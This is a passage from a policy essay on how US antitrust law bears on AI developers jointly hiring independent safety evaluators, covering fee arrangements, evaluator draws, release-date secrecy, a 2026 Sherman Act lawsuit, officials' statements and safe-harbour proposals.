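A law would remove most of the difficulty. If Congress required developers to retain licensed verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would, developers would be obeying the law instead of privately agreeing on whom to hire.

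### Fees, draws and release dates

Some of the best ideas for keeping evaluators independent create new problems under competition law. If six developers agreed to pay $400,000 for every evaluation, they would be fixing a price, which American law condemns even when buyers do it. A shared fund is easier to defend if the developers only pay a levy into it and an independent office agrees on fees with each evaluator separately. The office should not tell developers what their rivals' evaluations cost.

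Even then, one office would be buying most of the world's frontier evaluations and could push fees so low that good evaluators move to other work. The office should publish how it decides whether a quote is reasonable, and let an evaluator with unusually high costs explain them.

Drawing evaluators by lot is also legally unusual, because evaluators assigned to clients no longer compete for them. If the evaluators agreed among themselves to divide up the developers, a court would probably treat the agreement as illegal per se. A draw run by an independent office has a much better justification, since it stops developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but no American court seems to have ruled on anything like it. Evaluators should have no vote on how the draw works. Assigning only a third of evaluations by lot at first, as suggested earlier, would leave 64 of the 96 open to competition.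 The results would help the developers in court if assigned evaluators wrote more accurate reports than those developers chose, but would otherwise help a plaintiff.

The office would also need to know when developers plan to release their models. If OpenAI learned through the office that Google's next model was due in March, it could delay its own release or bring it forward. Within the office, only the staff who schedule evaluations should see these dates, and listed evaluators should not share them with other clients.

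Rules about how long to wait before a release carry more risk. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as the offer and other executives' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to what they call "collective restraint" (quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, The Korea Times, 2026).

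The lawsuit shows how someone might challenge an agreement that delays every member's models, although it is not about evaluators and the plaintiffs may lose. A requirement of 20 working days of testing is easier to defend than a general 60-day pause, because its length is based on the work involved. Developers should also be free to start testing early enough to finish before their planned release date. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argued that a coordinated pause is the kind of safety cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. This is another reason to keep any joint pause in a separate agreement, so that the approved list could continue if a court struck down the pause.

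### What companies and officials have said

The companies disagree about whether they need a waiver to cooperate on safety. Amodei wrote that the American government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later, on 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Bloomberg first reported his remark. Reuters repeated the report but could not independently verify it, according to CNA's *OpenAI is working with Anthropic, Google on AI safety, Bloomberg News reports*.

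The two statements may be compatible, because Amodei also wanted companies to slow down together, whereas Lehane was talking about work on safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Work on safety can range from sharing a warning about a flaw to refusing to hire an evaluator, and Lehane's remark doesn't establish that every form of it is legal. The lawsuit's plaintiffs cite OpenAI's willingness to proceed without an exemption as evidence against the company.

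American officials have shown little interest in granting an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair who warned of "moat digging", said everyone should be "deeply suspicious", though he stressed this was his personal opinion. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further, calling the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The Justice Department has sounded more open to cooperation under existing law. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said that anyone at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, but Woodward did not endorse the planned Standards Authority or any approved list. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reported that his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, said in April that the department talked "every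 single day" about how to support American AI without allowing unlawful collaboration.

Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement covers information such as malware signatures, but not prices, customers or business plans. An alert system through which one evaluator warns the others about a newly discovered flaw would closely resemble this kind of sharing. A rule about whom developers may hire would not, because it restricts which evaluators they can buy services from.

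A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has a similar gap. As described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data, but it would not protect a promise to use listed evaluators. The article also relayed a report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill.

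### Who wants a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which companies know in advance that they will not face some or all of the usual penalties. In December 2024, American competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on working with competitors, which had included safety zones for some kinds of cooperation. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article critical of developers' joint safety work, says the agencies asked for comments on replacements in early 2026. It also says an analysis in Lawfare proposed that Congress create safe harbours for safety cooperation. The Mercatus Center, which generally favours free markets, asked for guidance on several kinds of cooperation, including standards and safety testing. Anthropic had also asked for guidance, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

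Another group suggested a safe harbour for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. This would give little protection to an industry-wide list, which is useful because it covers most of the market.

Others doubt that developers need new protection. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more freedom to coordinate than the dispute over a waiver suggests. They are probably right about shared research and warnings. It is less clear that developers may legally promise to use only listed evaluators, because that could put a rejected firm out of business.

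Congress could reduce that uncertainty without a broad exemption by extending the 2004 Act to developers that use a qualifying list. A wrongly rejected evaluator could still sue for its losses, but not for triple that amount. The protection should apply only if the list has open criteria and an independent appeal, and developers have no role in individual admissions. It should not cover agreements on fees, release dates or the pace of research.

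Developers can use the Justice Department's business-review procedure without waiting for Congress. Companies describe a plan, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. Developers could submit the exact wording of their promise, the admission rules and the fee arrangements before anyone signs. A favourable letter would not bind courts, states or a rejected evaluator, although a judge might find it persuasive. The developers should also ask the European Commission for its view, since a list that satisfied American law could still violate European law if it did not recognise equivalent evaluators.
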